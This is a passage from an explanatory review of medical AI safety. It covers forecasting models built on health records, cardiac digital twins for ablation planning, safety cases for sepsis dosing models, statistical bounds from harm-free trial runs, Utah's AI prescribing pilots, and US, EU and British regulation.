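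A less obvious problem is that EHRWorld receives the real doctors' orders during a simulation. Doctors usually give potassium because a patient's potassium is low, so the order is a clue to the next result. This helps the forecast when the orders come from real doctors. But if a user told the simulator to give potassium to a patient with a normal level, it might predict a low level, because the two usually appear together in the records. Mu and colleagues did not test alternative treatments and list this as future work.

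### Asking language models about the future

A general language model can also forecast directly from a patient's notes. Willems, Butterworth and colleagues (2026), in *Future Querying*, split each patient's notes at a random date and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions that a later note would answer. They discarded questions whose answers were obvious from the earlier notes. This produced 164,911 questions about 9,733 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, and a second set about patients invented by Gemini.

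Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 answered more than half the questions about the real patients correctly, and both scored just over half. The four best models all scored above half on the invented patients. Claude ran with reasoning switched off, and newer models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. Models trained specifically for medicine did worse than general models of similar size.

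Willems and colleagues then fine-tuned three small open models on questions and answers from other patients. Accuracy on the intensive care notes rose by 12 to 22 percentage points, to between 43% and 46%, and the weakest model gained the most. A hospital could run models of this size on its own computers without sending records to an outside company.

It is hard to judge how good 50% is, because nobody measured how clinicians would do or how many questions a model could answer without seeing the patient's history. Fine-tuning may have partly taught the models what radiology reports usually contain, such as whether a breathing tube is still in place. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and marked the answers, and the researchers checked only some of its marks by hand. Willems and colleagues use the scores to compare models, not to measure clinical accuracy, which seems right. They also consider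 good answers necessary but not sufficient to show that a language model has learned how patients change.

### A perfect forecast with the wrong treatment effect

An invented example shows why even perfect forecasts would not be sufficient. Suppose each unit of a drug raises blood pressure by 2 mmHg, and doctors always give exactly enough to reach 70. A patient at 60 receives 5 units and a patient at 50 receives 10. Two models then fit every record perfectly:

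- Model A: next pressure = 70
- Model B: next pressure = current pressure + 2 × dose

If the patient at 60 receives no drug, Model A predicts 70 and Model B predicts 60. Model B is right, but data from these doctors could never show that, because they always treated patients with the same pressure the same way. Real doctors vary more in how they treat similar patients, but this variation helps only if the records contain the reasons for it that also affect the outcome. This is the problem of confounding again.

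Learned models do make this mistake. Fan and colleagues describe a study of eight datasets with real actions. In five of them, the direction of the actions' effects was already known, so the researchers could check whether changing an action moved the forecast in the right direction. In four of those five, the most accurate forecasting setups performed at or below chance. Training that rewarded the correct direction improved these results without changing the forecast error, so accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model had the effect right.

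The error can be very large. Another model, trained on a health campaign's records of 147,173 patients, predicted the share who would reach the campaign's intended outcome. When the researchers removed all future campaign contact from the model, the predicted share rose from 31% to 89%. They attributed the rise to differences between patients who had received more contact and those who had received less, and did not conclude that the campaign was harmful.

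A simulator's predictions also depend on how the treatment is defined. Staff tend to change several ventilator settings together. In a study of 945,707 hours of intensive care, changing one setting in a simulator altered its prediction less than copying all the settings of a comparable patient. If the training data include no cases where one setting changed alone, the simulator's prediction for such a change is mostly extrapolation.

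### Four levels of capability

Fan and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026, screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. To qualify, a study had to test a learned model of how a medical state evolves; predicting a single future outcome was not enough. More than half of the 14 were available as preprints. The review adopts four levels from earlier work by Qazi and colleagues and sets out the minimum evidence for each. Each level also requires the evidence for the levels below it.

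| Level | What the model does | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasts under usual care | Delphi-2M | Accurate probabilities in later patients and at other hospitals |
| 2 | Forecasts under a stated action | EHRWorld | Changing the action moves the forecast by the right amount and in the right direction |
| 3 | Compares actions for one patient | CLARITY | A causal question fixed in advance, enough similar patients on each treatment, checks for hidden confounding, comparison with trials |
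| 4 | Plans a series of actions | SepsisAgent | A safety case, staged tests in real care and continued monitoring |

The review assigns the last three examples to their levels, and Delphi-2M fits the first because it has no treatment variable. CLARITY uses a series of scans to compare candidate treatments, but only on previously collected data. The levels describe what a model can do, not how well it has been tested. SepsisAgent is at the highest level, although most of its evidence comes from the kind of record that makes level 3 claims difficult to support. The evidence for Delphi-2M is stronger, but it supports a much smaller claim.

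One way to test the higher levels is to have a model predict the results of a trial that was not used to train it. Fan and colleagues report that HealthFormer, a model of human physiology, did this for a personalised nutrition trial and recovered individual changes in laboratory measurements over six months. Another safeguard is to reject questions that the data are insufficient to answer. CaMeWM, which simulates a treatment that blocks the blood supply to liver tumours, accepts a proposed regimen only if comparable patients have received it. Its evaluation covers only 79 episodes, so there may be few comparable patients for any one regimen.

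The death rates in a trial don't show how many patients a change of treatment would save and how many it would harm. Suppose 30% of patients would die on treatment A and 20% on treatment B. Moving everyone from A to B would prevent a net 10 deaths per 100 patients, but it might do so by saving 10 people and harming nobody, or by saving 30 and killing 20 who would have survived on A. A trial can't distinguish these cases, because the death rates are the same in both and no patient receives both treatments at once. Fan and colleagues cite an audit in which simulators' estimates of the risk under each treatment agreed, but their estimates of how many patients a switch would harm differed. Trial death rates therefore can't confirm a simulator's predictions about which individuals will benefit.

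### Building a heart to plan an ablation

Models of the heart's electrical activity are based on physics rather than past treatment decisions. They help with ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that begins in the heart's lower chambers. It often arises after a heart attack leaves a scar. Strands of living muscle can survive inside the scar and conduct slowly, which can let an electrical wave travel round the same loop repeatedly. In catheter ablation, a doctor destroys a small area of tissue to break the loop, but it is hard to choose which area to destroy.

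*AI in the EP lab* describes how engineers build a digital twin for this purpose. They first mark the heart's chambers and any scar on a CT or MRI scan. Software turns the marked scan into a three-dimensional mesh of small elements. The engineers then assign each region its electrical properties, such as how fast it conducts. If they also have the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity taken from the skin, they can place the heart in a model of the chest and compare the simulated ECG with the real one.

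A common equation for the spread of the electrical wave is

∂*V*/∂*t* = ∇·(*D*∇*V*) − *I*(*V*, *q*) / *C*

*V* is the voltage across the cell membrane and *C* is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. *D* controls how easily the voltage spreads to neighbouring tissue, so it is low in diseased muscle and zero in dense scar. *I* is the current through the cell's channels, and *q* is the state of those channels.

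These properties determine how long a loop must be. After a wave passes, tissue can't fire again for a short time, so the loop must be longer than the wave's speed multiplied by that recovery time. With a recovery time of 0.25 seconds and a speed of 60 cm a second, the loop must be longer than 15 cm, which is hard to fit into one part of a heart. If scarring slows the wave to 12 cm a second, the loop only has to be longer than 3 cm.

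The engineers then run virtual pacing. The program delivers a series of electrical beats at one site, adds an early beat and checks whether a wave keeps circling. It repeats this from other sites. If a loop appears, an engineer can mark a narrow part of it as destroyed and pace again, since blocking one loop may leave another. The aim is to find a set of burns that stops every loop without destroying more muscle than necessary. A doctor can't try several sets of burns in a real heart, because burnt tissue doesn't recover.

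A model built once before a procedure is a "digital twin" only in a loose sense, because nobody updates it afterwards. The vancomycin program is closer to a true twin in that respect, since it revises its estimate with every new blood level.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

How far a doctor can rely on such a model depends on three kinds of check. According to Fan and colleagues, the US National Academies identified all three as basic research needs for digital twins.

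Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and it requires no patient data. If the mesh is too coarse, a simulated wave can slow down or stop for no physical reason. Suppose a wave takes 60 milliseconds to cross a block of tissue on a coarse mesh, 52 on a finer one and 51 on a finer one still. The first mesh was too coarse, so a loop found on it may be an artifact of the mesh.

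Researchers validate the model by comparing it with the real heart. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* reports that the simulated ECG of a loop closely matched recordings from patients whose scars came from poor blood supply. The researchers had to try several versions of each patient's scar to find the best match. The result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because trying more versions can only improve the best match. A stricter test would use the ECG to pick a version and then check its predicted loop against other data, such as the place where ablation stopped the rhythm.

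Uncertainty quantification measures how much the answer changes when the inputs vary within reasonable limits. On a scan, scar differs from healthy muscle only in brightness, so someone has to choose the cut-off between them. A slightly different cut-off can remove a thin strand of living muscle from the model, and the loop with it. The same study therefore simulates many versions of the scar and combines all the plausible loops into a heat map of places to ablate.

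If one site belongs to a loop in 17 of 20 versions and another in only 4, the first is clearly the better target. That doesn't mean ablation there has an 85% chance of success, because all 20 versions may share the same wrong assumption about how fast scarred tissue conducts. Varying every uncertain input at once takes a lot of computing. Five inputs with three values each require 3⁵, or 243, combinations, each paced from several sites. The study's method gives results in nearly real time, which makes this kind of check far more practical in a hospital.

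### How far heart models have got

The most established digital twin in cardiology simulates blood flow. *Digital twins for cardiac electrophysiology* describes how a program uses the shape of the coronary arteries on a CT scan to calculate whether a narrowing seriously restricts the flow. Researchers have compared its results with measurements taken inside the arteries and tested it in randomised trials. The program has regulatory clearance in Europe and the United States, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends it. It was easier to validate than an ablation plan because a doctor can measure the quantity it predicts in the same patient.

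There is less evidence for rhythm problems. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, researchers have compared patterns of burns on models of individual patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* cites a multicentre randomised study which found that the method was feasible and could predict the most effective pattern. This is useful evidence for a related procedure, but ventricular tachycardia involves different scars and loops.

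The same review expresses optimism that, for ventricular tachycardia, virtual hearts can find small targets and guide a procedure even without mapping from inside the heart. *The Integral Role of Cardiac Imaging in the Electrophysiology Field* cites a study in which a digital twin revealed the loop, but concludes more cautiously that researchers still have to establish how well the method works in clinical settings. Even after a loop is found, the doctor has to reach it with a catheter and destroy it completely.

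Researchers are also extending the method to other diseases. In *Genotype-specific Digital Twins for Arrhythmia Ablation Targeting in Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy*, Zhang, Prakosa and colleagues (2025) use it to predict ablation targets in a genetic heart disease that mainly affects young, athletic people. In this disease the abnormal rhythm often returns after conventional ablation, so better targets could help a good deal.

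*A paradigm shift toward full-cycle management of atrial fibrillation* describes digital twins and AI as already partly embedded in clinical workflows. Several of its examples are simulation studies, including one on the effect of gaps in a line of burns and another on the risk of clots. They may improve how doctors plan procedures, but they are not evidence that patients do better.

A trial of ablation for ventricular tachycardia should measure how often the rhythm returns. If it returned in 40% of patients after ordinary ablation and 30% after ablation guided by a model, the trial would need about 700 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of patients for a specialised procedure, but far fewer than a trial would need to detect a realistic fall in sepsis deaths.

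### Data, cost and typical failures

| | Models trained on records | Heart models |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hundreds of thousands of people or admissions | One patient's scans and often an ECG |
| Main cost | Training, after which each forecast is cheap | Scanning, marking and simulating every new patient |
| Range | Any event that appears often enough in the records | One organ and a few questions |
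| Source of the treatment effect | What happened after past treatment | Physical equations |
| Typical failure | Repeats the habits of past care | Misses scar or gets the tissue's properties wrong |

Training can be fairly cheap by the standards of modern AI. Delphi-2M has only 2.2 million weights. Willems and colleagues needed 68 to 210 hours on one graphics processor for each pass through the intensive care data, and made at most two passes. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the longest run would cost about $1,260. Getting access to good records is probably harder than paying for training. Much of the cost of the heart models is staff time and scans, although faster software should make each patient's model cheaper to prepare.

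A patient's records also don't guarantee a personal forecast, because a model can produce a detailed future for that patient that is really the average for similar patients. Fan and colleagues describe an audit that tested whether a patient's own history improved a forecast beyond that average. In its example, which used breast MRI scans, the estimated benefit was compatible with zero. A heart model uses the patient's own anatomy, but its electrical properties may still come partly from other people's data.

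If a heart model omits a strand of muscle, a specialist may see the error by comparing the mesh with the scan. Confounding in a record-based model is harder to spot because the forecasts can remain accurate for years, until someone uses them to change treatment.

Some researchers combine the two approaches by giving a learned model facts about physiology. PHYSIO WORLD, a simulator of intensive care patients, includes 70 rules for the direction of 28 drugs' effects. Fan and colleagues report that it had the lowest error in five tests on patients unlike those in its training data, and that reversing the rules made its predictions worse. A rule that noradrenaline raises blood pressure would prevent the worst mistakes about vasopressors in sepsis, but a doctor or a program still has to learn from each patient's response how much a given dose will raise the pressure.

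## What must be shown before a clinical model is deployed

A model can do well on old records and still harm patients once somebody acts on its output. The cause may be a fault in the model, a wrong patient weight in the chart, an update that changes the model's behaviour, or a tired doctor who accepts a bad dose. A safety case must cover all of these. British regulators have long required safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and defence systems. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) presents part of a safety case for a model that recommends drug doses.

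### A safety case for a sepsis model

The first step is to state the intended use: who will use the system, for which patients and for which decision. Jia and colleagues, for example, trained a model by reinforcement learning on MIMIC-III, the database used for the AI Clinician, to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressors for adults with sepsis. In their workflow, a doctor chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation and makes a final decision, and then a nurse gives the drug. Most advisory software shows its recommendation first, but having the doctor choose beforehand lets researchers measure how much the advice changes the doctor's decision. Jia and colleagues would drop the initial choice after a successful evaluation, but that would remove a safeguard and require a revised safety case.

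The next step is to find the hazards, the situations that could harm a patient. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant asked what would happen if staff left something out, did something unnecessary, acted late or made a mistake. They found six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change of dose.

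The paper examines in detail what happens when the dose of noradrenaline changes suddenly. The drug's level in the blood halves within seconds or minutes, so a new dose acts almost at once. A sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

The team then listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Only five concerned how engineers had designed or trained the model. Most of the others could still occur with a perfect model. They included a kinked tube, a faulty pump, a nurse's calculation error, another patient's test results and a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation.

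Each cause needs a control, such as a pump alarm or a nurse who questions a strange order. For the model itself, Jia and colleagues required that sudden changes in its recommendations be close to clinicians' own practice. They tested this on 2,160 patients by finding each patient's largest change between consecutive doses, and counted any change above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute as hazardous.

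| | Patients with a hazardous change |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

The original model failed badly. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), the paper on the simulator of that name, suggests a likely reason: a rule that looks only at the patient's current state can change the dose abruptly. To limit such changes, Jia and colleagues added the change from the previous dose as an input to the model and penalised large jumps during training.

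They consider the requirement met, but that judgment is generous because the modified model still makes hazardous jumps in almost three times as many patients as doctors do, and the requirement never specified how close the model had to come. The 0.75 cut-off for a hazardous jump is also too lenient. The model chooses among five dose levels with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between zero and the top level exceeds the cut-off. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 multiplies the dose by almost 20, but the difference is 0.746, so neither the penalty nor the test covers it. A model trained this way could learn to make that jump instead. The results put all changes below 0.75 in one category, so they can't show whether it did.

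The safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim, that the risk from fluids and vasopressors is controlled, splits into claims about each drug, each hazard and each control, and every branch has to end in evidence, such as the table above. Jia and colleagues completed one branch and marked the others, including everything about fluids, as still to be developed. The published case therefore demonstrates the method, but a hospital could not use it to justify treating patients with the model. Jia and colleagues intended it as a step before a pilot study.

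After deployment, monitoring shows whether the argument still holds. Jia and colleagues suggest checking whether deaths from sepsis change, but detecting a realistic change would take thousands of patients. A hospital could learn sooner by counting how often the model recommends a sudden dose change and how often doctors accept it.

### Several hazards at once

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician against four hazards: leaving low blood pressure untreated, giving the maximum vasopressor dose when pressure was already high, giving no fluid to a patient who probably lacked it, and giving the maximum amount of fluid to a patient who already had too much. They then retrained the system with a penalty for each.

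Doctors made an unsafe choice at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079 and the retrained version at 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors but still about one in every 52 decisions. A penalty during training makes an unsafe choice less likely, whereas a fixed limit outside the model can prevent it altogether, as the caps in insulin pumps do. In sepsis, a strict limit could also block a large dose increase that a collapsing patient needs, so doctors would have to be able to override it.

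Some of the doctors' "unsafe" choices were probably reasonable. They left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and a patient with a brain injury may need a high pressure. Counts like these are still better evidence than the off-policy scores, which were 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If survival still earned 100 points and death lost 100, these scores would imply that about one patient in 400 would die under the original system and that half died under the doctors, and neither figure is believable. Festor and colleagues call their analysis "necessary but not sufficient".

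### What changes with a language model

The sepsis model can recommend only 25 combinations of doses, so testers can examine every one. A language model can write any dose in any unit, add unrequested advice, or answer a question outside its intended use. No team can list all the ways free text might be wrong. Developers can reduce this problem by making the model fill in fixed fields, which an ordinary program checks against limits.

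Language models can also be surprisingly fragile to small changes in wording, such as using a drug's brand name instead of its generic name. Bitterman (2024), in *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels*, a presentation to an FDA advisory committee, describes a test question in which researchers replaced "leuprolide" with "Lupron", which doesn't change the correct answer. A safety test should therefore present the same case in several wordings, including those that local staff use.

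How a hospital sets up a model may matter more than which model it chooses. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, which included different ways of supplying evidence. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for only 8%. Models within a family also differ, so the 8% doesn't mean that all models are equally safe. But a hospital can't rely on a developer's results if it uses a different prompt or retrieves documents differently.

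Even a good local test can become out of date when the model is updated. According to Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, vendors often change commercial models without notice. They cite a widely used model whose accuracy on a simple task fell from 84% to 51% in four months. The example appears to date from 2023, but the risk remains wherever a vendor can replace the model. Published studies often omit the details needed to trace such changes. Yost and colleagues cite an analysis of radiology studies in which only 21.5% reported the model's version and date of access, and 43% reported the full prompts.

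A safety case for a language model should therefore name the exact version, prompt, settings and connected tools, and treat any change to them as creating a new system until tests show otherwise. Bitterman recommends regularly rerunning a locked set of test cases, recording prompt versions and auditing the questions users ask. A small test set would reveal a fall from 84% to 51%, but changes in rare errors need a much larger one. Detecting a rise in harmful answers from 0.5% to 1% would take about 4,700 cases per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same cases.

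Few studies have tested language models in clinical practice or monitored them after deployment. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies of language models. Nine involved real clinical use, six were controlled trials, and nine described monitoring after deployment.

### How much a run of safe patients proves

If a system harms each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* patients all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm, set this chance to 5%:

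(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm. The last column of the table gives the chance that a system which harms one patient in 1,000 would harm nobody in the test.

| Patients, none harmed | Rates the test can exclude | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 90% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 61% |
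| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 5% |

A single harmed patient raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The bound holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they recognise only half, a study of 500 patients gives the same bound as a study of 250 in which every harmful error is recognised.

A system can also be safe on average but fail for one group of patients. If 5% of patients have a skin tone that the model reads badly, a test on 500 people includes only about 25 of them. Even if none of the 25 is harmed, the true rate of harm in that group could be as high as 11%.

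When a language model is updated, results from earlier patients may not apply to the new version. If a vendor replaces the model every month and a clinic treats 500 patients a month, the clinic can't show with 95% confidence that a version's error rate is below about 0.6%, even if no errors occur. Combining data across versions could show a lower rate, but only if the developer can show that the versions behave alike.

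### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. In the third, physicians check a sample each week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

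If physicians find no harmful prescriptions in the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If they find none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. The final relaxation of physician review may come slightly later, at about patient 600, because KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers roughly the 500 patients after the first 100. If physicians still found no harmful prescriptions by then, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%. In the first stage, physicians also correct mistakes before they reach patients, so this stage measures how often the AI makes bad recommendations and provides little evidence about patient outcomes.

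Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases in advance. If independent reviewers had checked all 10,000 for harmful errors and found none, that would rule out rates above 0.03%, a much lower limit than the first 600 patients can establish. But agreement with clinicians doesn't directly measure harm. Disagreement in up to 4% of cases could mean hundreds of dangerous errors or none, because good doctors can also disagree about harmless choices, such as which cream to prescribe.

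The pilot's narrow scope makes these loose bounds easier to accept. The AI treats only adults with mild or moderate acne, and it prescribes only skin treatments from a list the company approved beforehand. A reviewer can check who should not have each treatment on the list. If one is unsuitable in pregnancy, a program can block the prescription until the patient answers a question about pregnancy. The worst likely harm is also much milder than the harm from a wrong vasopressor dose. However, a short list of treatments does not guarantee the right diagnosis, since a rash in a photograph may not be acne.

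The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), suspends certain state rules for 12 months but does not endorse the technology. It prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service and leaves the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. According to KSL, Nolla must also send the state monthly reports, including patient numbers and any outcomes it has observed. Patients check in weekly, so the company should hear about irritation or treatment failure, at least from those who keep answering.

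### Utah's renewal pilot

An earlier Utah pilot covers drugs that can do more harm. In it, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which they check a random sample of about 10%. If none of the 250 were harmful, that would rule out harm rates above 1.2% for that class. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take 3,000 reviewed renewals with no harm, and at a 10% sample the AI would have to issue about 30,000 renewals for physicians to review that many.

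The company reports that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, according to Deseret News (2026). That means four disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.8%. The figure also doesn't establish whether renewals are safe. Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewing a drug often requires judgement about whether the patient's condition has changed, blood tests are overdue or side effects have appeared. This is a good objection because the old prescription was right for the patient's earlier state, and an automated interview can miss a change.

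In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. In mid-2026, a practitioner was still authorising every request, and testers who attacked the system had found vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot had therefore produced evidence about supervised renewals but hardly any about a system working alone.

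### The law in the United States, the EU and Britain

The Cures Act excludes decision support software from US medical device rules only if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must work from medical information, such as records and guidelines. It must advise health professionals, not patients, and it must let those professionals review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxes an earlier limit by saying that the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

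The fourth condition is hard for language models to meet. A model can cite a guideline for the doctor to read, but its written explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. An assistant that lists options from a patient's notes could plausibly qualify for the exclusion, but an insulin controller can't, so the FDA regulates it as a device.

Nolla's system analyses photographs and prescribes for patients, so it seems to fail at least two of the conditions. Utah can't waive federal rules, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe.

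US law allows a developer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the developer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer doesn't need a new application for each of those updates. Such a plan suits retraining on new data better than replacing the underlying language model, since few developers can predict what a vendor's next model will do.

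EU device law already applies to software that informs diagnosis or treatment. An independent body normally has to assess such software before sale, and the requirements are strictest where a wrong decision could cause death. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, device law remains the main protection for patients.

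In England, two NHS standards require a safety case for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. The division makes sense because a hospital knows about its own pumps, staffing and records, and the manufacturer doesn't. Jia and colleagues argue that the standards assume conventional programming and fit poorly with systems that learn from data. Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, has been testing AI products with their developers since 2024 in a scheme called AI Airlock. In 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules.

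### Can clinician review catch the errors?

Many safety arguments rely on a doctor to catch the model's mistakes. If the model makes a harmful error in 4% of cases and the doctor catches 80% of those errors, the rest still reach patients in 0.8% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians in the Kenyan clinics fully or partly adopted 67 of 115 harmful recommendations. If the doctor in the example caught only the remaining 42%, harmful errors would reach patients in 2.3% of cases.

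Physicians may also check a model's output less carefully as the model improves. A physician who checks 20 prescriptions a day from a system that makes one error in 1,000 will see an error about once every 50 working days, and may have stopped looking closely by then. Bitterman warned the FDA's committee that hospitals can't rely only on human oversight. She also asked whether doctors who edit a model's draft adopt its reasoning.

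The timing of a doctor's review also matters. A doctor who checks acne prescriptions daily can stop a bad one after the patient has used the cream once or twice. Daily review would be too late for noradrenaline, because a bad prescription could kill the patient within minutes.

A draft Utah law tries to define proper review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The draft lists five practices that don't count as proper review. It separates assistive systems, which need a provider's decision before anything happens, from directive systems, which act first under an approved protocol, and autonomous systems, which work without meaningful review. Nolla's three stages seem to correspond roughly to these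 classes, so the state would be right to expect evidence at each stage beyond the success of the previous one.

A safety case needs a measured rate at which human reviewers catch the model's errors. Hospitals can measure this by planting known errors among the model's outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal speed and workload. Someone else has to remove any planted errors the reviewers miss before they reach a patient. Ferreira and Rosa found that 44 of their 78 studies specified human oversight, but even a good definition of oversight doesn't show that it works.

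### Do strict rules delay benefits?

Supporters of faster deployment point to patients who now get no care. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that about a third of Americans live in areas short of health care, and Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, cites long waits, high prices and a lack of staff. Trials also cost money, need trained clinicians and may end after the version they tested is obsolete. Delaying deployment harms patients who would otherwise wait months for a dermatologist.

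Yost and colleagues argue instead that journals and regulators should require checks that are now only recommended. Their argument has some support, since voluntary guidelines have not improved reporting. Trials can also be fairly quick. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients within four months, though it still could not detect a modest benefit.

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off between delay and harm, a tool would help one patient in 200, and 100,000 people a year could use it. Each year of delay would then deny 500 people the benefit. A test on 500 patients finds no serious harm, but the true rate could still be 0.6%, or 600 people a year. If the harm and the benefit are equal in size, releasing the tool could do more harm than delaying it. A longer test would settle the question, and the benefit lost while it ran would be small compared with that lost in a year's delay.

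Requirements for deployment should be stricter when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse. For acne creams, it is reasonable to let patients benefit while evidence accumulates, provided the state has decided beforehand what rate of harmful errors would stop the pilot. Reaching a certain number of patients is not a good enough reason by itself to loosen supervision. For a system that sets vasopressor doses, gathering evidence during use would risk deaths that a test in shadow mode might have prevented.

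The evidence a developer needs also depends on what the developer claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It finds or summarises facts correctly | Clinicians compare its output with unedited local records and grade the harm from each error | Exam scores |
| It diagnoses or triages safely | Results in new patients, including missed emergencies and people with incomplete histories | Accuracy on finished case reports |
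| It predicts what will happen | Accurate probabilities in later patients and at other hospitals | A good fit to the training data |
| It predicts the effect of a treatment | A randomised trial, or a causal analysis fixed in advance and checked against trials | Accurate forecasts under usual care, or an unvalidated simulator |
| It controls a measurement, such as glucose | A trial that records the measurement and any dangerous extremes | Success in simulation alone |
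| It improves patients' health | A randomised trial large enough to detect a realistic benefit | Better notes or fewer rated errors |
| It seldom causes serious harm | About 3/*p* patients without an event to exclude a rate above *p*, with reliable follow-up | A few hundred patients without a problem, if the harm is rare |
| It never exceeds a fixed limit | Checks of the code that enforces the limit, including when a sensor or connection fails | A penalty during training |
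| Clinicians will catch its errors | The share of planted errors they catch in ordinary work | A rule that somebody must sign |
| A new version is as safe as the last | The same tests on the exact new version, then a staged release with monitoring | The vendor's general benchmark results |
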